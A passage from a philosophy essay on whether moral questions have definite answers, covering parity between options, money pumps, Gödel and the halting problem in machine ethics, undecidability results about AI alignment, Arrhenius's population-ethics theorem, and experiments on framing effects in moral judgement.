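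Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a comparison of two drinks. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to you than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to say what fact you could be missing.

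Chang also offers a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular case. In it, the lawyer's salary rises gradually from one so low that music is clearly the better career to one so high that law is. If the careers always have an exact ranking, there may be a salary at which they are equally good. Moving from fifty cents below that salary to fifty cents above it would then take law from worse to better, and Chang finds it incredible that a single dollar could do this. Someone who blames ignorance can accept it, because an exact boundary has to fall somewhere. The drinks are therefore the stronger example, though Chang grants that a sceptic could concede the point about drinks and still blame ignorance when the comparison is about careers or justice.

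Raz thinks the woman is missing nothing. The careers are incomparable, and "even omniscience will not yield a true comparison", as Chang puts the view. He also thinks some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, this is because someone prepared to put a price on companionship is incapable of having it, not because they think companionship is worth more than the money. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

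She also objects more generally to Raz that if two careers can't be compared at all, reason can't guide the choice between them, and the woman can only pick one arbitrarily. Yet choosing a career seems to be something people use reason for. Raz can reply that the woman has good reasons for either career and that neither is worse, which is all a reasonable choice needs.

Chang thinks the careers are on a par. She agrees with Raz that neither is better and that they are not equally good, but she uses "incomparable" only for things that can't be compared at all. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi, each very slightly less gifted than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so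 they are comparable. Chang thinks that one small difference in talent can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Chang's series looks like the old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the series works only because "comparable" is vague in the way "heap" is. Chang replies that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, though she admits this may not be decisive.

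Two options could still be on a par even if this argument fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are on a par when a person may reasonably prefer either. On this account, any exchange rate from 4 to 6 would be reasonable.

John Broome thinks the trouble is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. For some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald, however carefully we count their hairs. On Broome's account, each exchange rate between values is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. Law is better than music at some rates and not at others, so "law is better than music" is neither true nor false. Oddly, "law is better than music, worse than it or equally good" is still true, because it is true at every rate.

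Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument depends on a principle that Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, considers implausible. Applied to the careers, the principle implies that law is better than music if "music is better than law" is false and "law is better than music" is not false. Law would then have an edge, and perhaps an edge is enough to make it better. But in a borderline case, "law is better than music" is neither true nor false, and the principle would make it true. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, offers a formal model that allows both vague comparisons and incomparable options.

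Chang thinks vagueness also fails to explain why the choice is hard. If a form asks a borderline bald man whether he is bald, he can tick either box and forget about it. But if the woman flips a coin to choose between law and music, she may still wonder whether she chose well. This difference is real, but it may only reflect the higher stakes, since people do agonise over vague words when a prison sentence depends on them.

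Ignorance and vagueness can also go together. Some philosophers hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find, so a man stops being bald at a precise number of hairs. If they are right about "better than", there is an exact truth about how law and music compare, but no amount of research would reveal it.

Ignorance is therefore the only explanation on which the woman could still discover which career is better, and even then the truth may be out of reach. Raz, Chang and Broome disagree about what it means that neither career seems better, but all of them deny that there is a definite winner. (This doesn't make a moral theory incomplete in Gödel's sense, because "neither is better" can be the theory's answer.)

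### Trading in circles

Many decision theorists think that a rational agent must have a complete ranking, because otherwise someone could exploit her. Such arguments usually start with someone whose preferences are circular. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. She trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to trade B for A, so she ends up with what she started with but less money. Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, including the axiom that preferences must be complete.

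The woman with two careers could go through a similar cycle:

1. She has law at 81,000, and someone offers her music instead. Law is not better, so she may accept.
2. She has music, and someone offers her law at 80,000. Music is not better, so she may accept.
3. She has law at 80,000, and someone offers her law at 81,000 for a fee of 500. She gladly pays.

She is back where she started and 500 poorer, and the cycle can begin again.

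She is better off than the person with circular preferences, because her values permit the first two trades but don't require them. She can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. At step 2 she would turn down law at 80,000, because she gave up law at 81,000 to get music. She keeps music, which is no worse than what she started with, and loses no money. The money-pump argument works only if she has to judge each offer without regard to her earlier trades. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, and adds that the argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

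No single ranking of the three careers would explain the choices of a woman who follows this rule, because her choices depend on her history. She might seem to treat music as better than law at 80,000, but the rule would have let her take law at 80,000 if she had started with music and never been offered law at 81,000.

The rule can look arbitrary if she sees nothing wrong with either trade on its own. Broome thinks that she can change her mind about law if she disowns her earlier choice, but that endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Others point out that careers go well only for people who stick to them. That is a good reason not to keep swapping careers, but it wouldn't apply to swapping drinks.

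Even if the trading argument worked, it would show only that she needs some complete ranking. She could pick an exchange rate of 4.7 at random, apply it to everything and be safe from exploitation without learning whether law is better than music. Some people in AI safety expect sufficiently advanced artificial agents to satisfy axioms like completeness. If they are right, a superintelligence would rank every pair of options, but this would not be evidence that every pair has a true ranking.

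### What more intelligence could settle

A more intelligent adviser could help with most hard choices, because most people who face one lack ordinary facts. If it could predict that the clarinettist would be bored within five years, the choice might stop being hard. It might also find a third job that pays better than law and is more satisfying than music. Anyone could see that this job is better than both without deciding how much pay a given amount of satisfaction is worth.

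When the ordinary facts don't settle the question, the adviser might still discover the right exchange rate, if a knowable one exists, by comparing people's judgements across many clearer cases. But if the rate is unknowable, as some philosophers think the exact boundary of baldness is, the adviser would be no more able to find it than the woman. On Broome's view, the adviser could work out which cases are borderline and suggest a more precise meaning for "better", but people would have to decide whether to adopt it.

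If Raz or Chang is right, an adviser that called one career better would be mistaken, however intelligent it was. Chang thinks the woman can then commit herself to music and so give herself a reason she didn't have before, which the adviser can't do for her. It is less clear how this would work for the conflicts that interested Berlin, because a government that commits itself to liberty also commits the citizens who would have chosen equality.

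## Whether a moral theory can be complete

The third premise in the case against moral knowledge is that every moral theory leaves some question with no answer at all. A theory that ranks neither law nor music above the other doesn't count as an example, because it has still answered the question of which is better. The premise is plainly true of simple theories. "Keep your promises" doesn't settle whether to eat meat. Someone could add a principle about animals, then one about taxes, and hope to cover everything eventually, but writers who apply Kurt Gödel's work to ethics think this could never succeed.

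### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about theories in a strict sense. Such a theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them by logic. The theorem applies if the theory meets three conditions:

- It is consistent, so it never proves both a sentence and its denial.
- A computer could check whether any given sentence is one of its axioms, and so whether any supposed proof is correct.
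- It contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For every such theory, there is a sentence about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, but the logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.)

Gödel's main device was to give every sentence a number, as Bischoff (2026) explains in *How Gödel numbers turn mathematical laws against themselves*. This turned the question of whether a sentence has a proof into a question of arithmetic. Gödel could then write an arithmetical sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this theory". If the theory proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, and it would contradict itself. So a consistent theory can't prove G, which means that G is true.

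### From arithmetic to ethics

In the Aeon essay that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Elad Uzan asks whether there could be true ethical propositions that no machine could ever prove. He thinks an AI can apply the principles of an ethical theory to complicated cases but does not come up with new principles. His argument seems to run like this:

1. An AI that reasons about ethics starts from axioms and derives their consequences.
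2. Any consistent system of this kind with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence undecided.
3. So there are moral truths that the AI can't prove.

Gödel's theorem doesn't show that a moral theory must leave some moral questions unanswered, because the sentence Gödel found is about numbers. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, so their theory probably does contain enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. But the question it leaves open might be whether some very long equation has a whole-number solution. Accounting uses arithmetic too, and that doesn't mean some tax bills can't be calculated.

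A moral theory may also fail to meet the conditions of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Some mathematical theories are complete, such as Mojżesz Presburger's theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A moral theory on which every act is permissible settles every question about what is permissible, so completeness by itself isn't much of an achievement. W. D. Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement and never offered a list of axioms that a computer could check. The truths of arithmetic together form a complete and consistent theory even though no computer could list its axioms, and moral truths might be like that.

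In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), the logician Rachael Alvir points out that Gödel's undecided sentences are undecided only relative to one system. A larger system can settle them, though it will have undecided sentences of its own. Likewise, a moral philosopher who meets a case that her principles don't cover can add a principle.

She still has to know which principle to add. Mathematicians have a similar problem with the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms don't settle it, and mathematicians could add axioms that prove it or axioms that disprove it. This example is closer to the problem in ethics than G is. But the problem is the old one of finding moral premises, which philosophers would face even without Gödel's theorems.

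Uzan's first step is doubtful as well. The Indian Express' editorial *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* notes that language models use probability and statistics rather than formal logic, though it adds that probability and statistics are formal systems too. That is true of the mathematics inside a model, but the model's moral opinions are not theorems and needn't be consistent. Alan Turing saw in 1947 that results like Gödel's limit only machines that never make mistakes. A machine that sometimes guesses may be right about a sentence it can't prove, as people often are.

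### Whether people can do better

Even if the argument worked against machines, people would have an advantage only if they had some ability that machines lack. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they do, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed his argument. Lucas argued that for any machine supposed to be equivalent to a human mathematician, there is a sentence like G that the machine can't prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so she isn't equivalent to the machine. Philosophy Now's *Mathematics Morality and Machines* argues that there is an unbridgeable gap of this kind between people and computers in morality as well as mathematics.

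The usual objection is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the theory is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To go further, the person has to know that the theory is consistent. She may well know this about a simple theory of arithmetic. But a theory that captured everything she would ever accept as proof would be enormously complicated, and Gödel's second theorem implies that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose therefore seem to assume the ability they want to establish. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Around 1900 the idea that any description picks out a set seemed obvious, until Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

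Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which Barcsák (2025) discusses in *The Ethics of Logic*. He thought either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. He hoped for the former but didn't claim to have proved it. Even if that hope was right, the human advantage would be in arithmetic, which wouldn't obviously help anyone choose between liberty and equality.

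### Buttons and programs

Gödel's limit can apply to a moral question. Imagine an endless row of numbered buttons, each wired to a computer with a different program. Pressing a button gives a bystander a mild electric shock and starts the program. If the program ever halts, the computer releases a drug that cures a hundred people, who can wait as long as it takes. If it runs forever, the shock helps no one. Suppose everyone agrees that pressing a button is right if its program halts and wrong if it doesn't.

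Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can sort the buttons. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction is "halts", the program loops forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

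No correct moral theory with checkable axioms can prove, for every button, whether pressing it is right or wrong. If one could, we could take any button and go through the theory's proofs in order until we found a proof that pressing it is right or a proof that it is wrong, and this procedure would be the checker that can't exist. So Uzan's conclusion is true in a narrow sense, since for any such theory there are true sentences about right and wrong that it can't prove.

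However, the moral part of the problem was easy, since everyone already agreed that a mild shock is worth a hundred cures. The hard part is finding out whether a program halts, which nobody can always do. Many buttons are still easy to judge, since a program that prints "hello" and stops obviously halts. The difficulty also disappears if there is a deadline, as there is in nearly all real moral decisions. If the patients will be dead after a trillion steps of the program, we only need to know whether it halts within a trillion steps, and we can find that out by running it.

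Passamonti applies the halting problem to machine ethics by restating moral problems as "algorithmic moral questions". But a machine can stop deliberating at a set time and act on the best answer it has, as a doctor does in an emergency.

### The claim that perfect alignment is impossible

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) apply undecidability to alignment. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*, their proof reduces predicting an AI agent's behaviour to the halting problem. Their 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, concludes that any AI capable of general intelligence will "inherently explore behaviours outside predictable constraints", and that perfect alignment is therefore unattainable.

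A more general result, Rice's theorem, helps show how much of this is right. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it does. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to alignment. They agree that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but add that engineers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations that are themselves provably aligned.

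These claims are compatible, because a test that fails for some programs may still work for the one we care about. An unpredictable system can also be controlled. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program without running it, but if the program only chooses from a list of legal moves, its programmer can prove that it will never make an illegal one.

This shouldn't reassure anyone much, because nobody knows how to define "aligned" as precisely as the rules of chess, and developers train today's language models instead of assembling them from proven parts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that the results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use but leave room for verifying restricted systems, which seems right. If human behaviour is computable, no general procedure could certify people as aligned either.

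Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose building AI systems with different values that keep one another in check. They tested the idea in ten debates between language models on ethical topics such as euthanasia, and found that the open models' opinions changed much more than those of the proprietary models. This is some evidence that such groups don't settle on one view, but very weak evidence that they would be safe. It also has nothing to do with the normative part of alignment, since Melo and colleagues simply assume a function that captures human values, and someone still has to decide what goes into it.

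### Arrhenius's theorem

In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice as limits on deduction, and a result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius as a trade-off, where people want several things that they can't have together. Arrhenius's result is a bigger problem for moral theories than the limits on deduction, because it shows a conflict between moral judgements.

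Arrhenius works on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The problem goes back to Derek Parfit. Three imaginary worlds illustrate it. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so lives at 1 or 3 are barely worth living.

| World | Who lives in it | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
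| A+ | 1 billion people at 100 and 99 billion at 1 | 199 billion | 1.99 |
| Z | 100 billion people at 3 | 300 billion | 3 |

A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. Z seems better than A+, since it has just as many people, more wellbeing and no inequality. But then Z is better than A, even though everyone in A has a wonderful life and everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

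Many people would rather say that A+ is worse than A. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that this way out has a price. His theorem covers any complete ranking of populations by wellbeing that satisfies three principles:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
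- **Minimal non-extreme priority:** for some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.

Every such ranking implies at least one of the following:

- **The Repugnant Conclusion:** for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which all lives are barely worth living.
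- **The Sadistic Conclusion:** it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good ones.
- **The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** a population with perfect equality can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less wellbeing.

The conflict arises roughly like this. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can say that A is better than Z. If she also rejects the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, Z is at least as good as A+. So A is better than A+, which means that adding 99 billion people with lives worth living made things worse. If adding one person with a slightly bad life instead would have been a smaller loss, she has arrived at the Sadistic Conclusion. She could avoid it by treating one slightly bad life as a worse addition than any number of barely good ones, but minimal non-extreme priority limits how much weight she can give that life.

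Each of the best-known theories implies one of the unwelcome conclusions. If only total wellbeing counts, Z is best. If only the average counts, it is better to add one miserable person to A than to add 99 billion people with a wellbeing of 1, because one person hardly changes the average.

None of this shows that a moral theory must be incomplete. The theory that only total wellbeing counts ranks every pair of populations, and some philosophers accept it even though it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking fits all the judgements on his list. His result applies to every reasoner, including a superintelligence, though a superintelligence might discover which judgement is mistaken. Anyone who finds all the judgements obvious has inconsistent moral beliefs, which is a problem for extending Lucas's argument to ethics.

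In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) argued that the impossibility theorems apply to the many AI systems that have a utility function, because such a function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. He argued that the theorems also apply to measures that governments already use, such as the value that the US Environmental Protection Agency puts on a statistical life. In his view, systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should instead have uncertain objectives, such as a ranking with gaps or a set of complete rankings with a probability for each.

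He also showed how an impossibility theorem puts a lower limit on uncertainty. For example, Arrhenius's three principles and the denials of his three conclusions can't all be true, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. At least one of these six claims therefore has a chance of one in six or more of being false, and no person or machine can coherently be more than about 83% confident in every one of the six.

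Uncertain objectives may not solve the problem, because the system still has to act. If it scores each option by its average across the candidate rankings, those scores form a new complete ranking, and Arrhenius's theorem applies again. A ranking that leaves some options uncompared avoids the theorem, but then somebody has to decide how the system chooses between those options.

### Questions that may have no answer

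The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that it may be a mistake to search for a theory without such drawbacks. He uses the term "moral indefinability" for the idea that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions. He is only moderately confident of the details.

Ngo argues in part that human concepts lack sharp boundaries. Nobody can say exactly when a big flat rock on stilts counts as a table, or whether a virus is alive, and he doubts that anyone will find precise criteria for contentment or boredom, which matter morally. He also thinks our intuitions developed for much smaller problems than the ones we now apply them to. In ordinary life, killing children is terrible and choosing not to have any is fine. But human extinction seems terrible even if it happens because everyone chooses not to have children.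 It is not obvious that one set of principles can respect both judgements, or that there is a fact about which one we should give up.

A moral realist can reply that this shows only that the questions are hard. People disagreed for centuries about whether heat is a substance or a form of motion, even though there was a right answer. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was still a young subject and might make much more progress. Ngo concedes that his view is harder for a realist to accept. It is more plausible if moral claims are more like tastes, since nobody expects a simple theory to specify exactly which foods a person enjoys.

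Some stance-dependent views appeal to what people would accept after ideal reflection to restore definite answers. Ngo objects that there is no single ideal version of a person. Someone might accept a moral claim after reading the arguments in one order and reject it after reading them in another. If neither order is the right one, there may be no fact about what she would accept after ideal reflection. In that case, a more intelligent reasoner could predict both outcomes perfectly without finding a definite answer.

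Ngo sees only one sure way to complete ethics, which is to raise future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way, and the thought horrifies him. Developers could build a machine without those intuitions. A machine that had never had the intuition that A is better than Z could adopt a complete theory without discomfort, but its acceptance would not be evidence that the theory was true.

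## What cognitive biases do to moral judgement

Psychologists can partly test Richard Ngo's worry about the order of arguments by giving people the same moral problems in different words, or in a different order, and seeing whether their answers change. The answers often do change, and the fourth premise in the case against moral knowledge depends mostly on such experiments.

### Lives saved and lives lost

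In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes described in deaths, so they read that 400 people would die under the certain option. In the first group 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% of the second group did.

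A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in wording or order that leaves the facts the same. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on the effects of wording, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose wording favoured an answer would lean further towards it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

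Small experiments with weak results were mostly missing from the collection, presumably because nobody had published them. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate fell to 0.22, a small effect but clearly not zero, which lowers the 64% to about 56%.

The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because about 85% of the 243 results sorted by scenario concern one kind of choice. Of these 243 results, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variants with a different catastrophe or number of victims.

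People who give different answers may not be making a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". If so, the safe programme does sound better in the first version.

### Whether philosophers do better

People with years of practice in moral reasoning also tend to answer the two versions differently, even though the options are the same. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for everyone else were 83%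 and 43%.

The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took much longer to answer, but the wording affected them as much as it affected the others. Philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects did no better, though there were few of them.

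This counts against Mandel's explanation, since experts presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Each participant also answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and the second answers were closer to those people usually give to the wording the participant had seen first. If people simply took different facts from the two wordings, each wording should have had the same effect whether it came first or second.

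Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether the order of cases affects people's judgements, using versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

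People condemned Push regardless of order, but their view of Switch depended on what came before it. Those who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side, while those who had just condemned a similar killing rated it 4.2. As a result, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, but only 24% did when Switch came first. Professors who specialised in ethics seemed to shift more than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 of them, so the difference may be due to chance.

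*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which the order of the cases also influenced whether philosophers accepted related principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers use to explain the difference between the two cases. It holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), a blog post on the results, reports that 62% accepted the doctrine if they saw Switch first and 46% if they saw Push first. When the order of another pair of cases influenced them in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%.

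He concluded that philosophers may use their skill mainly to find principles that fit verdicts they have already reached. If he is right, correcting our judgements about cases by appealing to principles would be risky. But the finding did not replicate. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The order of the cases still affected their verdicts, so the evidence for that effect is much stronger.

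In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a later experiment in which moral philosophers and laypeople judged five scenarios, each testing a different bias. By their strict standard, only a version of the disease problem swayed the philosophers. Laypeople also changed their answers about diverting a shark, depending on whether the question mentioned the five swimmers this would save or the fisherman it would kill. So philosophers may have an advantage in some cases. Across all five scenarios, though, the two groups did not differ significantly, and Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted where the philosophers would do better.

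### Birds, cows and bad tastes

People also respond surprisingly little to the number of victims. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that were killing migrating birds. They told one group that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

The survey also described these numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People who paid attention to the percentages may have thought the problem was tiny in all three versions. But David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a similar effect with human lives in 1997. A programme that would save 4,500 refugees seemed more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000.

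Other studies are about animals that people eat. Brock Bastian and colleagues asked participants to rate the mental capacities of 32 animals. The more willing people were to eat an animal, the less of a mind they thought it had (a correlation of −0.42). This could just mean that people avoid eating animals they consider intelligent, so the researchers also ran experiments.

In one study, participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then rated how much moral concern a cow deserves. The beef eaters gave an average of 5.57 out of 7 and the nut eaters 6.08. The difference is modest, and both groups still thought the cow deserved a lot of concern. In another study, participants read about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea, and those who learned that people there eat them thought the animals less able to suffer. Whether people killed the kangaroos made no difference, which suggests that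 thinking of an animal as food is enough to make it seem less able to suffer.

Some famous results have not held up in later research. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 students a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and found that the bitter drink made them judge wrongdoing much more harshly. When researchers repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples, they found almost no effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on disgust in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to about zero when they corrected for unpublished results. So disgust at something unrelated, such as a bad smell, seems to have little effect on our moral judgements, and less than the way a choice is described.

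### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the 2021 meta-analysis, thinks framing effects undermine the intuitionism that Ross and Huemer defend. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in some circumstances, and we ought to know this, then in those circumstances they are justified only if we can confirm them by inference from other beliefs.
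2. If framing affects moral intuitions in some circumstances, they are unreliable there.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified without independent confirmation.

If your bathroom scales gave a different weight depending on which foot you stepped on first, you would want to check your weight on another pair, but you wouldn't conclude that you had no weight or that nobody could find it out. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is similarly limited, because he allows that arguments could justify moral beliefs. Huemer could accept much of this conclusion, because his own principle allows for grounds for doubt.

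Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but says that the second requires knowing how large the effect is, since a real effect can be too small to matter. She therefore used the published experiments to work out how many people would have given the same answer under either frame.

One of them was about a man who lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. Participants read one version in which the buyer was a stranger and another in which he was a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She infers that the order decided the answer for 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have answered the same either way. Across all the significant effects she found, this second share averaged 80%.

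Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is not justified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton thinks an intuition that is 80% reliable probably has some initial justification, though she says her intuitions about this are not very strong. She also expects everyday moral beliefs to be more stable, because most of the experiments used strange dilemmas that few people have firm opinions about.

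The 80% figure is probably too optimistic. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their answers. In the car experiment, people may have shifted in opposite directions, and these shifts would partly cancel out. The share of people whose answer depended on the order could be anything from 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people about both versions in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, because comparing separate groups cannot settle how large the effects are.

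Demaree-Cotton also left out the original disease problem, arguing that choosing a programme is not the same as judging what is morally right. The distinction is fair, but the excluded result was one of the largest. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that even when reframing doesn't reverse a verdict, it may change the verdict's strength. Such changes matter for anyone who, like W. D. Ross, has to weigh one duty against another.

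Still, she seems right that framing effects don't show that moral intuitions in general are worthless. Different wording seems very unlikely to persuade many people today that slavery is acceptable.

### Random error and shared bias

A moral judgement can stay the same however the question is worded and still be wrong. The planter's son, for example, would probably have defended slavery under any wording.

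We can learn little about how accurate people's answers are from how stable they are. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, 80% of people would keep the same answer whichever wording they saw, and the wording decides the answer for the other 20%. If both wordings are equally common, half of that 20% will be wrong, which is 10% of all answers. The stable 80% could all be right or all be wrong, so anywhere from 10% to 90% of all answers could be correct, and the experiment can't narrow that range.

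It matters whether people's mistakes are random or all lean the same way. Some look random. When 288 people judged the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, an average of 14% switched sides of the scale on each dilemma, and few said they had changed their minds. If errors like these are independent, we can reduce them by asking more people.

Suppose 101 judges vote on a moral question with two possible answers, and each independently has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

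P = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), summed over *k* from 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 101. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result in 1785.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
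| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the last column, a shared bias makes each judge slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so adding judges makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Someone who saw only the votes couldn't tell the two situations apart, because about 60% of the judges would agree in both.

The calculation also depends on the judges being independent. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority is right only as often as he is, and people who learned their morals from the same parents, churches and newspapers are partly in this position. (A language model trained on their writing would not be a fresh judge either.)

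Framing is a bias shared by people who see the same wording. In the disease problem, a majority would have adopted the safe programme if the ballot listed lives saved and rejected it if the ballot listed deaths. A bigger electorate would only have made each result more certain. Officials could print half the ballots in each wording to stop either wording from deciding the vote, but this wouldn't show which programme was right.

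### Spotting a bias without knowing the answer

People can find some biases even without an agreed list of correct moral answers. If a person approves of diverting a boxcar when the question mentions the five people saved, but condemns it when the question mentions the one person killed, she must be wrong in one of the two cases, even if we don't know which.

Even this test needs a small moral assumption, that the difference between the two versions doesn't matter. Demaree-Cotton gives the example of someone describing the case in a Scottish accent, which obviously makes no moral difference. It is less clear whether it matters that the person who has to kill is "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other, as in some experiments. She doubts that this effect is a framing effect, since readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. Horvath and Wiegmann found no clear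 sign of the effect in their own experiment, so it may not exist.

People's own principles can help decide what is irrelevant. In the 2015 experiment, some participants saw a version of Push in which the killer pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. Its average rating was 4.5, against 5.3 for pushing him by hand. Yet fewer than 15% of participants said it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, and most said it makes no difference. So physical contact seems to have influenced many people who would deny that it should.

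Each person in the bird survey saw only one figure, so nobody contradicted themselves. To say that their answers were biased because they neglected numbers, we have to assume that 200,000 deaths are much worse than 2,000. Nearly everyone would accept that, though it is less obvious that they are exactly a hundred times worse.

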